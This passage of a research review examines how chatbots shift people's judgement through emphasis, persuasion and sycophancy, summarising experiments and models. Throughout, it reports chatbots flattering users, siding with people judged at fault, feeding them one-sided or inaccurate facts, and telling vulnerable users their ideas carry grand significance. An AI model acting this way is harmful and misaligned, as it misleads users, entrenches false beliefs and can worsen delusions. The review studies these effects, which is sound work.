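Tailoring also makes omissions ambiguous. If a newspaper report leaves out convenience, readers may infer that it is a minor point. But if a chatbot's answer seems tailored to what the resident has already read, it may leave out convenience because she has already read about it.

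### Conversational inference from AI speakers

In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested whether people can follow an assistant that leaves out what they should already know. Their 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers that described four delivery drones, and clicked on any value that became critical. Before each 17-second scene, they read a briefing that covered either most or only a few of the problems to come. One group had a voice assistant that announced problems in full, as in "drone 3, battery low". The other group's assistant said only "battery low" when participants should have known from the briefing which drone to expect.

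The second assistant relied on the Rational Speech Act framework, which treats understanding as a Bayesian calculation much like the resident's. For each possible meaning, the listener multiplies how likely it was beforehand by how likely a speaker would be to choose those words to express it. A listener who expects trouble with drone 3 can therefore work out which drone's battery is low.

Participants generally managed this. They resolved short alerts only 2.6 percentage points less often than full alerts from the same assistant, and about half a second sooner after the alert began. They were also more likely to click first on a problem they had expected, which suggests they used their prior knowledge. The gap looks more serious in the preregistered analysis, which leaves out alerts about problems participants had already found. In that analysis, the odds of resolving a short alert were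 less than a third of those for a full one.

The experiment tested whether people could tell which problem the assistant meant, not whether they would infer from its wording that one problem mattered more than another. Participants had also already been told to look for every critical value. No group heard the same alerts from a person, so the results cannot show whether people reason about machines as they do about human speakers.

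Das and colleagues describe three earlier studies that bear more directly on that comparison. Nicholas Duran and colleagues found in 2011 that people tried to interpret ambiguous instructions from a computer partner as the partner would have meant them. In 2023, Jia Loy and Vera Demberg found that people expect a competent machine to have adapted its message to them, and expect this more readily the more capable it seems. But in a 2024 study by Alexandra Mayn, Loy and Demberg, people read less into an ambiguous message when they thought it came from ChatGPT rather than an adult, even though they rated ChatGPT's ability to communicate highly.

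The 2024 result suggests that even people who are confident in a chatbot's ability may not treat its emphasis as a sign of importance. The resident could believe that a chatbot knows everything about the bus plan and still think the order of its points is just how the software arranges text, so she would have little reason to infer anything from it. But the study used ambiguous messages, so it is only indirect evidence about how people interpret emphasis.

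### AI labels and trust

If people trust AI less than they trust other people, telling them that they are talking to an AI should reduce its influence. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an experiment with 5,198 people. Some talked to a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI, and others to one that claimed to be human. Both chatbots used the same language model and argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower fees that American state colleges charge local residents. A control group watched an unrelated video.

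The chatbots increased support for immigrants' access to benefits such as these by an average of 0.36 points on a five-point scale. The difference between the two labels was 0.00 (standard error 0.033), so the 95 per cent confidence interval excludes a label effect of more than about 0.065 points, roughly a fifth of the chatbots' total effect. After five weeks, the difference was 0.02 points, but this estimate is less informative because the data would also fit a label effect almost half as large as the remaining persuasion. Chen and colleagues cite three other studies from 2025 that also found little effect of labels.

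Trust may matter despite these results. A label changes who people think is speaking, but they may trust an AI system and an anonymous stranger about equally. Both chatbots also argued for one side, and the emphasis of any advocate, human or AI, is a poor guide to what matters. If people changed their minds because of arguments they could assess for themselves, the label would have made little difference. The label could still matter when someone asks a chatbot for a neutral overview.

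Testing that possibility requires measuring gatekeeping trust, but Xue and colleagues measured trust more generally. On seven-point scales, their participants rated ChatGPT 5.6 for trustworthiness and 6.0 for intelligence on average. Many users evidently think ChatGPT is knowledgeable, but these ratings don't measure whether they think it puts the most important point first. The researchers also collected the ratings after the conversation and treated them as outcomes, so they did not test whether ChatGPT influenced trusting users more. Trust did strengthen some effects of AI search summaries, but those summaries involved no conversation.

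### Displaying sources

Many chatbots now cite web pages. A user who can see the sources might rely less on the chatbot's judgement about what matters. Alternatively, a citation beside a sentence might make that sentence seem more important, or just more believable.

In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (December 2025), He and Liu compared five designs for an AI search assistant. Their 394 American participants used the assistant to research social media regulation, gene editing or universal health care, and then wrote a short essay. One design showed no sources. The other four put them in a list that users had to open, in cards that appeared when users pointed at a citation, at the foot of each answer, or in a sidebar next to the relevant text.

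People hovered over sources an average of 24 to 27 times when the details were always visible in the footer or sidebar, compared with 4 to 5 times in the other two designs. They rarely clicked through to a source, averaging fewer than one click per person in every design. The designs had little effect on how credible people found the assistant, although people found it more credible when the sidebar showed more citations.

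Only the sidebar significantly increased how much people changed their agreement with the claim they were researching, such as that the government should provide universal health care. He and Liu conclude that sources shown beside the text may make an answer more persuasive, but the evidence for this is weak. Unless they centred the citation counts, the estimate applies to a conversation with no citations, in which the sidebar would have been empty. The estimated advantage shrinks as citations are added and reaches zero at about 30, although this trend is not statistically significant.

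The analysis also controls for how often people hovered, clicked and wrote to the assistant, which the design could have changed, so the estimate may be biased. Agreement was one of nine outcomes that the researchers compared across four designs, so one p-value just below the usual threshold for significance could easily be due to chance.

Even a firmer result would have several possible explanations. The sidebar could make some claims more accessible by drawing attention to them, make them easier to believe, or lead users to infer that they are important. He and Liu asked about knowledge, interest and agreement, but not about the importance of particular points.

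### Persuasion through information

The largest chatbot experiments have tested which strategies persuade people and haven't measured which points people think are important. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 707 political issues and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it, for nine minutes on average, with a chatbot instructed to persuade them.

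Each chatbot randomly received one of eight sets of instructions. Instructions to provide many facts and pieces of evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinion by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 points for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, was less persuasive than the basic instruction. Tailoring messages with personal data added only about 0.4 points on average.

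Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. At that rate, the information strategy's advantage would correspond to about eight more claims. The number of claims accounted for an estimated 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion across all the experimental conditions.

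The claims didn't have to be true to change beliefs. One version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 per cent of its claims under the information instruction, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Telling another model to invent information produced more false claims but didn't make it significantly more persuasive, so falsehood itself didn't explain the persuasion.

The comparison between strategies doesn't completely isolate the effect of information. An instruction to provide facts may also make a chatbot's answers longer or more confident, and those changes could explain part of the claims' apparent effect.

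In later experiments, telling chatbots to use information did not generally make them more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, recruited 19,145 people for two experiments in August and November 2025. Chatbots discussed the minimum wage or college fees for undocumented immigrants, following either a plain instruction to persuade or the information instruction from the British experiments. The table shows how many percentage points each combination added to support for the chatbot's position, compared with a control group.

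| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 (August) | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 (November) | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the information instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT less persuasive. The evidence is clearer for GPT because, in the August experiment, GPT-4.1's loss of 4.4 points was more than twice its standard error, while the other models' gains were small enough to be due to chance.

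The researchers also had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Opinions did not change noticeably more in conversations with more explicit sources and numbers, but they did in those where the chatbot urged people to act. These are correlations, and a chatbot may call for action once a user has started to agree. The newer models may also have supplied plenty of facts under the plain instruction, leaving less for the information instruction to add. Even so, the results weaken the claim that more information reliably makes a chatbot more persuasive.

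### When a chatbot argues that an issue is important

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing importance. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots encouraged participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. Participants counted as having signed only if they submitted their name and email address. Control groups discussed an unrelated topic.

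The second experiment compared eight strategies, including one that used facts to argue for the "importance and urgency of the cause". This strategy increased support for the petitions the most but increased signing the least. It raised the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 points for a strategy that let the chatbot combine all the others.

Participants also reported how much they had learned from the conversation. Across the eight strategies, average reported learning was strongly correlated with the effect on support for the petition (r = 0.85) but not with the effect on signing (r = −0.16). The first experiment produced similar correlations across 15 conditions. With only eight strategies, however, the correlation with signing is very imprecise, and values from about −0.8 to 0.6 would fit the data.

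Research on news distinguishes agenda cueing, in which people infer that an issue is important from the emphasis it receives, from agenda reasoning, in which they are persuaded by reasons to think it important. Someone who learns from a chatbot how many children live in poverty has a reason to think the problem is serious, even if she gives no thought to why the chatbot mentioned it. The petition strategy therefore mainly tested agenda reasoning, and the researchers did not report whether it made the causes seem more important.

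The weak result for signing also leaves open whether inferred importance led people to act. All eight strategies increased signing substantially, and all involved several minutes of conversation about the cause and encouragement to sign. These conversations could have made the cause more accessible, suggested that it was important, or put social pressure on participants. Comparing the strategies cannot separate influences they had in common.

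### Why these experiments leave emphasis untested

When facts make a chatbot more persuasive, belief change or learning is the most direct explanation, because facts can change people's opinion of a consideration without changing how much weight they give it. The link between learning and attitudes in the petition experiments supports this explanation. So does the persistence of the effects in the 2025 experiments, where 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's initial influence remained after a month. Any extra accessibility from a single conversation would probably have faded by then, although opinions formed before it faded could have lasted.

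But giving more facts on one side also stresses that side more. In the British experiments, one model made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use information, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Twenty-five claims in favour of a policy keep people thinking about its benefits for longer than ten do, and people may infer from the amount of evidence that those benefits matter. The experiments did not give people the same facts with different emphasis, so they cannot show how much of the effect came from emphasis alone.

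None of these chatbot experiments reports response times for the considerations people discussed, or ratings of how important people thought an issue was after the chat. Some asked related questions. Xue and colleagues asked how severe climate change and microplastic pollution were, but a severity rating may mostly reflect a person's beliefs about the damage. He and Liu asked how interested people were in their topic, but a person can be interested in gene editing without thinking it a major national issue. The researchers in the petition experiments used polls about the country's most important problems, but only to choose some of the petitions.

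In a direct test, a researcher could randomly assign half the participants to ask a chatbot an open question about the night bus and half to ask specifically about its safety. Everyone would get the same answer, which would open with a long passage on safety. If people infer importance from the chatbot's choice to emphasise safety, the passage should make safety seem more important after the open question than after the safety question. If the passage works only by making safety accessible, safety should seem no more important after the open question.

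A question about safety also brings safety to mind, so the researcher would need a second version of the answer that opens with convenience. She could then compare the effect of changing the opening under each question. She would also have to ask participants about their beliefs, since someone who asked about safety may read the passage about it more carefully.

### Which findings carry over?

Each finding about human sources depends on a condition that chatbots may not meet.

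| Human finding | Condition it needs | For chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis has more influence when a credible source provides it | Users think the source knows the subject | Met for many ChatGPT users, judging by Xue and colleagues |
| News prominence is a cue for people with gatekeeping trust | Users think the source selects points by importance | Untested |
| People rely less on information they think nobody chose | Users think the chatbot chose what to stress | Unmet when the answer only follows the question; untested for order, length and repetition |
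| Listeners infer what a cooperative speaker means | Users interpret the chatbot's messages as cooperative | Met for the drone alerts of Das and colleagues; untested for importance |
| News frames changed importance ratings without changing response latencies | Both sides come to mind, whichever one the source stresses | Unmet in many one-sided persuasion chats; untested in balanced answers |
| Bringing an issue to mind is not enough to make it seem important | Users assess what comes to mind before relying on it | Untested |

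## By which route does sycophancy shift judgement?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose the positions that the chatbots argued for. A sycophantic chatbot takes its position from the user, so what it emphasises depends on what she already thinks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) lists several behaviours that researchers have called sycophancy: agreeing with false claims, endorsing a user's actions in a personal conflict, supporting her political views, and failing to question how she frames a request for advice.

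### Selecting points and affirming the user

If the resident tells a chatbot that she is inclined to support the night bus, a sycophantic reply may select points that favour her view, mentioning the shorter journey and leaving out the dark stops. It may also affirm her by saying that she is right or has thought carefully. A chatbot can tell her she is right without selecting any points, or list only the advantages without affirming her.

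| What the reply does | Accessibility | Inferred importance | Learning or belief change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects points on her side | Those points come to mind more easily | She takes the selection as a sign of what matters | The points include facts she did not know |
| Affirms her | Agreement reminds her of her own reasons | Praise for a reason suggests that it matters | She takes agreement as evidence that she is right |

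Affirmation may also make her more certain without changing her judgement. She might rate the plan +0.5 before and after the chat, but go from fairly sure of that rating to completely sure. Researchers therefore measure certainty separately from extremity, which is how far an opinion lies from neutral.

When the chatbot chooses points to match the resident's opinion, those points are no better evidence of what matters than an answer on a topic she chose herself. But she can allow for this only if she knows how the chatbot chooses its points.

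### Facts or validation?

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 participants, and used the third to separate the effects of selection and affirmation. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their perspective, another with one instructed to question it, and a third with one given no special instructions. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. Participants rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after the conversation. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal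 healthcare.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot increased extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeable chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28. The chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

These shifts are small and may not have appeared in every comparison. Rathje and his co-authors say in their summary that disagreeable chatbots reduced both extremity and certainty. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) are more cautious about the same research in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, writing that explicitly sycophantic or anti-sycophantic models "sometimes" shifted attitudes.

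The third experiment had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Some of the sycophantic chatbots supported the user's view with facts, while others validated the user without giving any, and the disagreeable chatbots were divided in the same way. People ended up with more extreme attitudes after talking to a sycophantic chatbot than after talking to a disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation drove people's enjoyment of the conversation.

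This is the most direct evidence that selection and affirmation have different effects. But as with Druckman's two sources, a significant effect in one condition and an insignificant one in the other do not show that the two effects differ. Because the effects were only two or three points, comparing them directly would need a large sample. Comparing sycophantic with disagreeable chatbots also does not show how much of the gap came from facts that supported users and how much from those that challenged them.

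### What one-sided facts could do

The experiment did not test how the facts changed attitudes. If a sycophantic chatbot gave the resident several facts about convenience, her average judgement of the night bus could rise from +0.5 to +1.5 by any of the routes that apply to a summary. She might think of convenience 70 per cent of the time instead of 50, or infer that it deserves a weight of 0.7. She might also learn that the bus runs more often than she thought and raise her evaluation of convenience from +3 to +5.

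The chatbots that gave no facts had no effect, which is weak evidence that sycophancy shifts judgement through learning or belief change rather than accessibility or inferred importance. A chatbot can validate someone's opinion by repeating her reasons and calling them important. If the chatbots in the experiment did this, they should have made those reasons more accessible and suggested that they mattered. The evidence is weak because a chatbot that gives facts also dwells on one side for longer and gives the user a better reason to think that side important.

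Researchers could test this by first giving everyone the same facts on both sides, then having the chatbot repeat only those that support the user's opinion. If attitudes still became more extreme, new information could not be the reason.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), a preprint, varies information and tone separately. Participants used an AI search tool to research ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates. The tool's results favoured or opposed the system, and its tone was either neutral or highly sycophantic. Biased information had a strong effect on attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller effect of its own. This agrees with Rathje and colleagues about the power of information, but suggests that affirmation can also influence opinions, at least on a subject few people have thought about.

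The biased information had less influence on people who already knew about ranked-choice voting, as we would expect if those who didn't were learning from it. It had more influence on people who believed that machines are generally objective and accurate, which fits any route that depends on trust. But it had less influence on people with more prior trust in AI, the reverse of what inferred importance predicts. In the search-summary experiment by Xu and colleagues, by contrast, trust in AI strengthened some of the effects.

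### Being told that you were right

Political facts are less relevant when someone asks a chatbot whether she treated a friend badly, and she already knows more about the quarrel than the chatbot does. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such conflicts in three experiments with 2,405 Americans.

The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done. On general requests for advice, the models did so 48 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be at fault in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them.

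In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from the forum. They read an AI reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the community that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot over eight turns. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows the average rating after sycophantic replies minus the average after non-sycophantic ones.

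| Experiment | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or machine-like replies | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with replies labelled human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants' messages to the other person followed the same pattern. In an exploratory analysis, 75 per cent of those who received non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who received sycophantic ones.

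These effects are much larger than the shifts in political attitudes. One reason may be that "you did the right thing" directly answers the user's question. If she thinks the chatbot is impartial, she can treat its approval as evidence about her conduct and change her belief without learning anything new about the quarrel. On gun control, she has probably heard many people agree with her already, so she learns little from another "you're right". The smaller effects in the live chats fit this explanation, since people have usually thought more about their own quarrels than about ones they were just asked to imagine.

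The experiments compared sycophantic replies with replies that disapproved of what people had done, so they cannot show how much sycophancy itself increased people's conviction. Criticism may have caused some of the gap by making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply but found that people often took it as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues compare sycophantic AI with a neutral AI that presents several perspectives, and in two of their five studies they also include an AI that challenges the user.

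### Leaving out the other person

Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective. They suggest that such replies narrow users' focus to themselves, and cite earlier evidence that self-focus makes people less willing to make amends.

Suppose the resident has quarrelled with a neighbour about noise from the bus stop. She rates her own behaviour +3 when she thinks of her lost sleep and −3 when she thinks of how she embarrassed him. If she gives the two thoughts equal weight, her judgement of herself is 0. If the chatbot doesn't mention the neighbour, and this lowers the weight of his embarrassment to 0.2, her judgement rises to 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−3) = +1.8.

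She could give his embarrassment less weight because it no longer comes to mind, which is an accessibility effect. Or she could infer from the chatbot's silence that his feelings matter little. She might also never have realised how embarrassed he was, in which case a reply describing his side would have given her new information. The researchers counted what the replies mentioned but did not ask participants what they had thought about or considered important. They also did not vary mentions of the other person independently of approval. The omission could therefore have weakened participants' intentions to repair the relationship, but so could the approval itself, because people who believe they were right have less reason to apologise.

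Cheng and colleagues' second experiment provides a test of whether sycophancy shifts judgement through trust in the source. They told some of the 801 participants that the reply came from a person and the others that it came from an AI, although an AI had written all of the replies. On seven-point scales, participants rated the supposed person 0.56 points higher for competence and 1.09 points higher for integrity. Yet the label did not significantly change how much sycophancy affected their conviction or their willingness to repair the relationship.

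This result weakens, but doesn't rule out, explanations in which influence rises with trust, including inferred importance and belief in a chatbot's verdict. Judging from the published confidence intervals, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a half-point difference between the labels, which would be a third of the total effect on conviction. People may also trust a human adviser's good intentions more without thinking she is a better judge of which points matter.

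By contrast, sycophancy increased participants' conviction that they were right, and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship, more when they thought the adviser was objective. However, people may call an adviser objective because it agreed with them. Many participants described sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and participants in experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

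### Growing confident without getting closer to the truth

A user who mistakes a sycophantic chatbot for an impartial one can reason correctly and still go wrong. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show this with a model of a Bayesian user, who updates her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. She has some initial evidence and several hypotheses. She tells the chatbot one hypothesis, h*, choosing it at random in proportion to how strongly she believes each one. The chatbot replies with a piece of data, d, and she updates:

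belief in h after the reply = p(d | h) × p(h) ÷ p(d)

Here p(h) is her belief in a hypothesis before the reply, p(d | h) is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true, and p(d) is the overall probability she assigns to the data. An impartial chatbot draws its data from the world as it is. If one of her hypotheses matches the truth, enough data will lead her to it. A sycophantic chatbot draws its data from the world as it would be if h* were true. She treats that data as independent evidence, although her own guess determined what she saw.

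We can work out what happens on average, over all the hypotheses she might state and all the replies she might receive. The probability that a sycophantic chatbot gives her the data d is the sum of p(d | h*) × p(h*) over her hypotheses. This is also how she calculates p(d), so the two cancel:

average belief in h afterwards = sum over d of [p(d | h) × p(h) ÷ p(d)] × p(d) = p(h)

Her average belief does not change, and the calculation does not depend on what is true. But individual users' beliefs do change. In an invented example, 100 residents wonder whether complaints about night buses are mostly about safety or mostly about noise. Under the safety hypothesis, 80 per cent of complaints are about safety, and under the noise hypothesis, 20 per cent are. Each resident starts out 60 per cent confident in the safety hypothesis, so 60 state it and 40 state the noise hypothesis. The chatbot then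 gives each resident one example of a complaint.

| Hypothesis they state | Residents | Belief in the safety hypothesis before | Average belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly safety | 60 | 60% | 74% |
| Mostly noise | 40 | 60% | 39% |
| All residents | 100 | 60% | 60% |

Five examples in the typical proportions would include four that support the resident's stated hypothesis. After seeing them, a resident who said "safety" would be 99 per cent confident in it, and one who said "noise" would be 98 per cent confident in that. Neither would have learned anything about the real complaints, and one of them must be wrong.

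The average stays at 60 per cent only because residents state each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it. If they all stated the more likely one, their average belief would rise to 74 per cent, whichever hypothesis was true.

In this model, the resident changes her beliefs because she is mistaken about how the chatbot selected its examples. If she knew that it was matching them to her guess, she would realise that it would give her the same sort of example whichever hypothesis was true, and her belief would stay at 60 per cent. The model involves neither accessibility nor changes in importance, though inferred importance depends on a similar assumption, that the source chose its points because they matter.

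In practice, a user may suspect sycophancy without knowing how strong it is. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents another formal model, in which telling users about sycophancy probably reduces the risk of false beliefs but does not eliminate it. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes the spiral as a loop in which the chatbot validates a user's idea, she becomes confident enough to propose a bolder version, and the chatbot validates that too.

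Preventing chatbots from inventing facts would not solve the problem. In the spiralling model, a sycophantic chatbot that keeps to facts misleads informed users more effectively than one that makes things up. This is probably because informed users can dismiss a claim that may be false, but have less reason to dismiss a true one. Facts can still mislead them if the chatbot leaves out others.

### The number game

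Batista and Griffiths tested their argument with 557 people and a version of Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task from 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they stated a hypothesis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and the chatbot, GPT-5.1, then showed them another three numbers.

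People often guess a narrower rule, such as "numbers that increase by two". A chatbot that follows this guess might show 8, 10 and 12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. An example such as 2, 8 and 14 fits the real rule but shows that the guess is wrong. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its examples.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
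|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Random examples led about five times as many people to the rule as the unmodified chatbot did. They also greatly reduced confidence. Most people who saw these unbiased examples learned that they were wrong but still did not find the rule.

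The evidence for some other comparisons is weaker. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting examples could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.14). Batista and Griffiths call the unmodified and confirming chatbots statistically equivalent in their effect on discovery, but they counted any difference smaller than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent. By that standard, even tripling the unmodified chatbot's discovery rate would barely have counted as a difference. Participants who saw random examples were also the most likely to leave without giving a final confidence rating, which makes their average rating less reliable.

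A fifth chatbot had instructions to praise participants enthusiastically but no instructions about which numbers to show. Of its users, 11.8 per cent found the rule, no worse than with the unmodified chatbot. This suggests that praise did little extra to stop people finding the rule, although the praising chatbot may also have chosen different examples.

Accessibility is unlikely to explain the main result, because participants had to infer a rule from a few numbers, not weigh whichever considerations came to mind. The experiment therefore shows that biased selection can mislead people through their beliefs alone. It does not measure how often this happens in conversations about politics or relationships, where people already have opinions and can think of their own examples.

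### When a sycophantic chatbot moderates opinions

A biased selection can still be more balanced than what the user was already thinking. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or had no chat, before making their choice.

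The researchers rated the conversations separately for supporting arguments, agreement and flattery. The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. In all 30 tasks, it was also more agreeable than disagreeable and more flattering than critical.

Yet it made people's choices less polarised. Compared with having no chat, talking to the chatbot took 0.22 standard deviations off the gap between the average choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions. Polarisation fell significantly in 10 of the 30 tasks and rose significantly in only one. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted an increase.

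Learning can explain why. Suppose the chatbot gives a supporter of the night bus eight arguments in favour and five against, roughly the average imbalance. She had already thought of six of the arguments in favour but only one of those against. She therefore learns two new reasons to support the bus and four to oppose it. Conlon and Schwardmann also favour an explanation based on information, partly because the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer.

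Accessibility and inferred importance could also explain the result. If 80 per cent of the considerations on her mind favour the bus, a reply in which about 60 per cent do may make her think of the opposing ones more often. She may also infer that they deserve more weight than she had given them. To predict which way a reply will shift a user's judgement, researchers therefore need to compare the chatbot's selection with the user's own thoughts, not with a balanced text.

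Making the chatbot more sycophantic reduced how much it moderated opinions, but the sycophantic version did not significantly polarise choices compared with no chat (p = 0.34). The researchers had instructed it to be more sycophantic in general, and separate ratings showed that it gave more one-sided arguments, agreed more and flattered more. These ratings don't show which of the three changed people's choices.

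The effect of a sycophantic chatbot thus depends heavily on what it is compared with. Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with deciding alone, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared it with a disapproving reply. A chatbot could moderate the opinions of people who would otherwise consult nobody and still leave people more convinced that they are right than a critical adviser would.

### Why users approve

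Users tend to prefer sycophantic replies, which may make them less likely to discount the replies or stop using the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot 6 to 9 per cent more and were about 13 per cent more willing to return to it with similar questions. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose to talk to them.

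More sycophancy does not always make a chatbot more popular. In the decision experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that ordinary chatbots may already provide about as much validation as users want. They compared their ordinary chatbot with 54 other models from eight companies and found that it was about as sycophantic as the average. They also found no clear trend towards greater sycophancy in newer models.

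Affirmation might strengthen the effects of selection by making users like the chatbot more. A user who enjoys validation may return more often and so read more points on her own side. If validation also makes her trust the chatbot, she may be more likely to believe its facts and to infer that the points it emphasises are important. An experiment that measures opinions after a single conversation would miss these effects, so affirmation could matter even if it had no direct influence on those opinions.

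Longer studies could detect effects of validation that extend beyond one conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 participants, one lasting three weeks. They report that sycophantic AI immediately gave people emotional support and esteem support (reassurance about their worth or abilities), and that it changed how they approached their closest relationships. These results concern relationships rather than the weight people give to considerations, but they show why validation may have such effects.

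### When the chatbot says that something is important

Sometimes users don't have to infer importance, because it is explicit in the chatbot's output. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, and some ascribed grand significance to what the user had done. For example, one user who kept pasting the same ritualistic text into new conversations received this reply: "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding."

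A user who believes such a statement changes her mind about her idea's importance because of what the chatbot told her, not because of how much space it gave the idea. In the night-bus example, a summary could similarly either lead with safety or state that safety is the main issue. Both can make readers give safety more weight, but the direct statement leaves them less to infer. If the chatbot repeated its claim over thousands of messages, it would also keep the idea on the user's mind, so accessibility could contribute too.

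These people were not typical users. Many came from a support group, some had already appeared in news stories about delusions involving chatbots, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. We therefore cannot use the logs to estimate how often chatbots make such claims to other people. Another limitation is that a language model did the labelling. Its agreement with the human researchers was only moderate, though nearly as good as their agreement with one another.

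We cannot establish cause and effect from the logs either. A user who says she has made a historic discovery may prompt grandiose replies, which may then strengthen her belief. Without comparable logs from people who came to no harm, we cannot tell whether chatbots' claims of importance produced the delusions or mainly echoed them.
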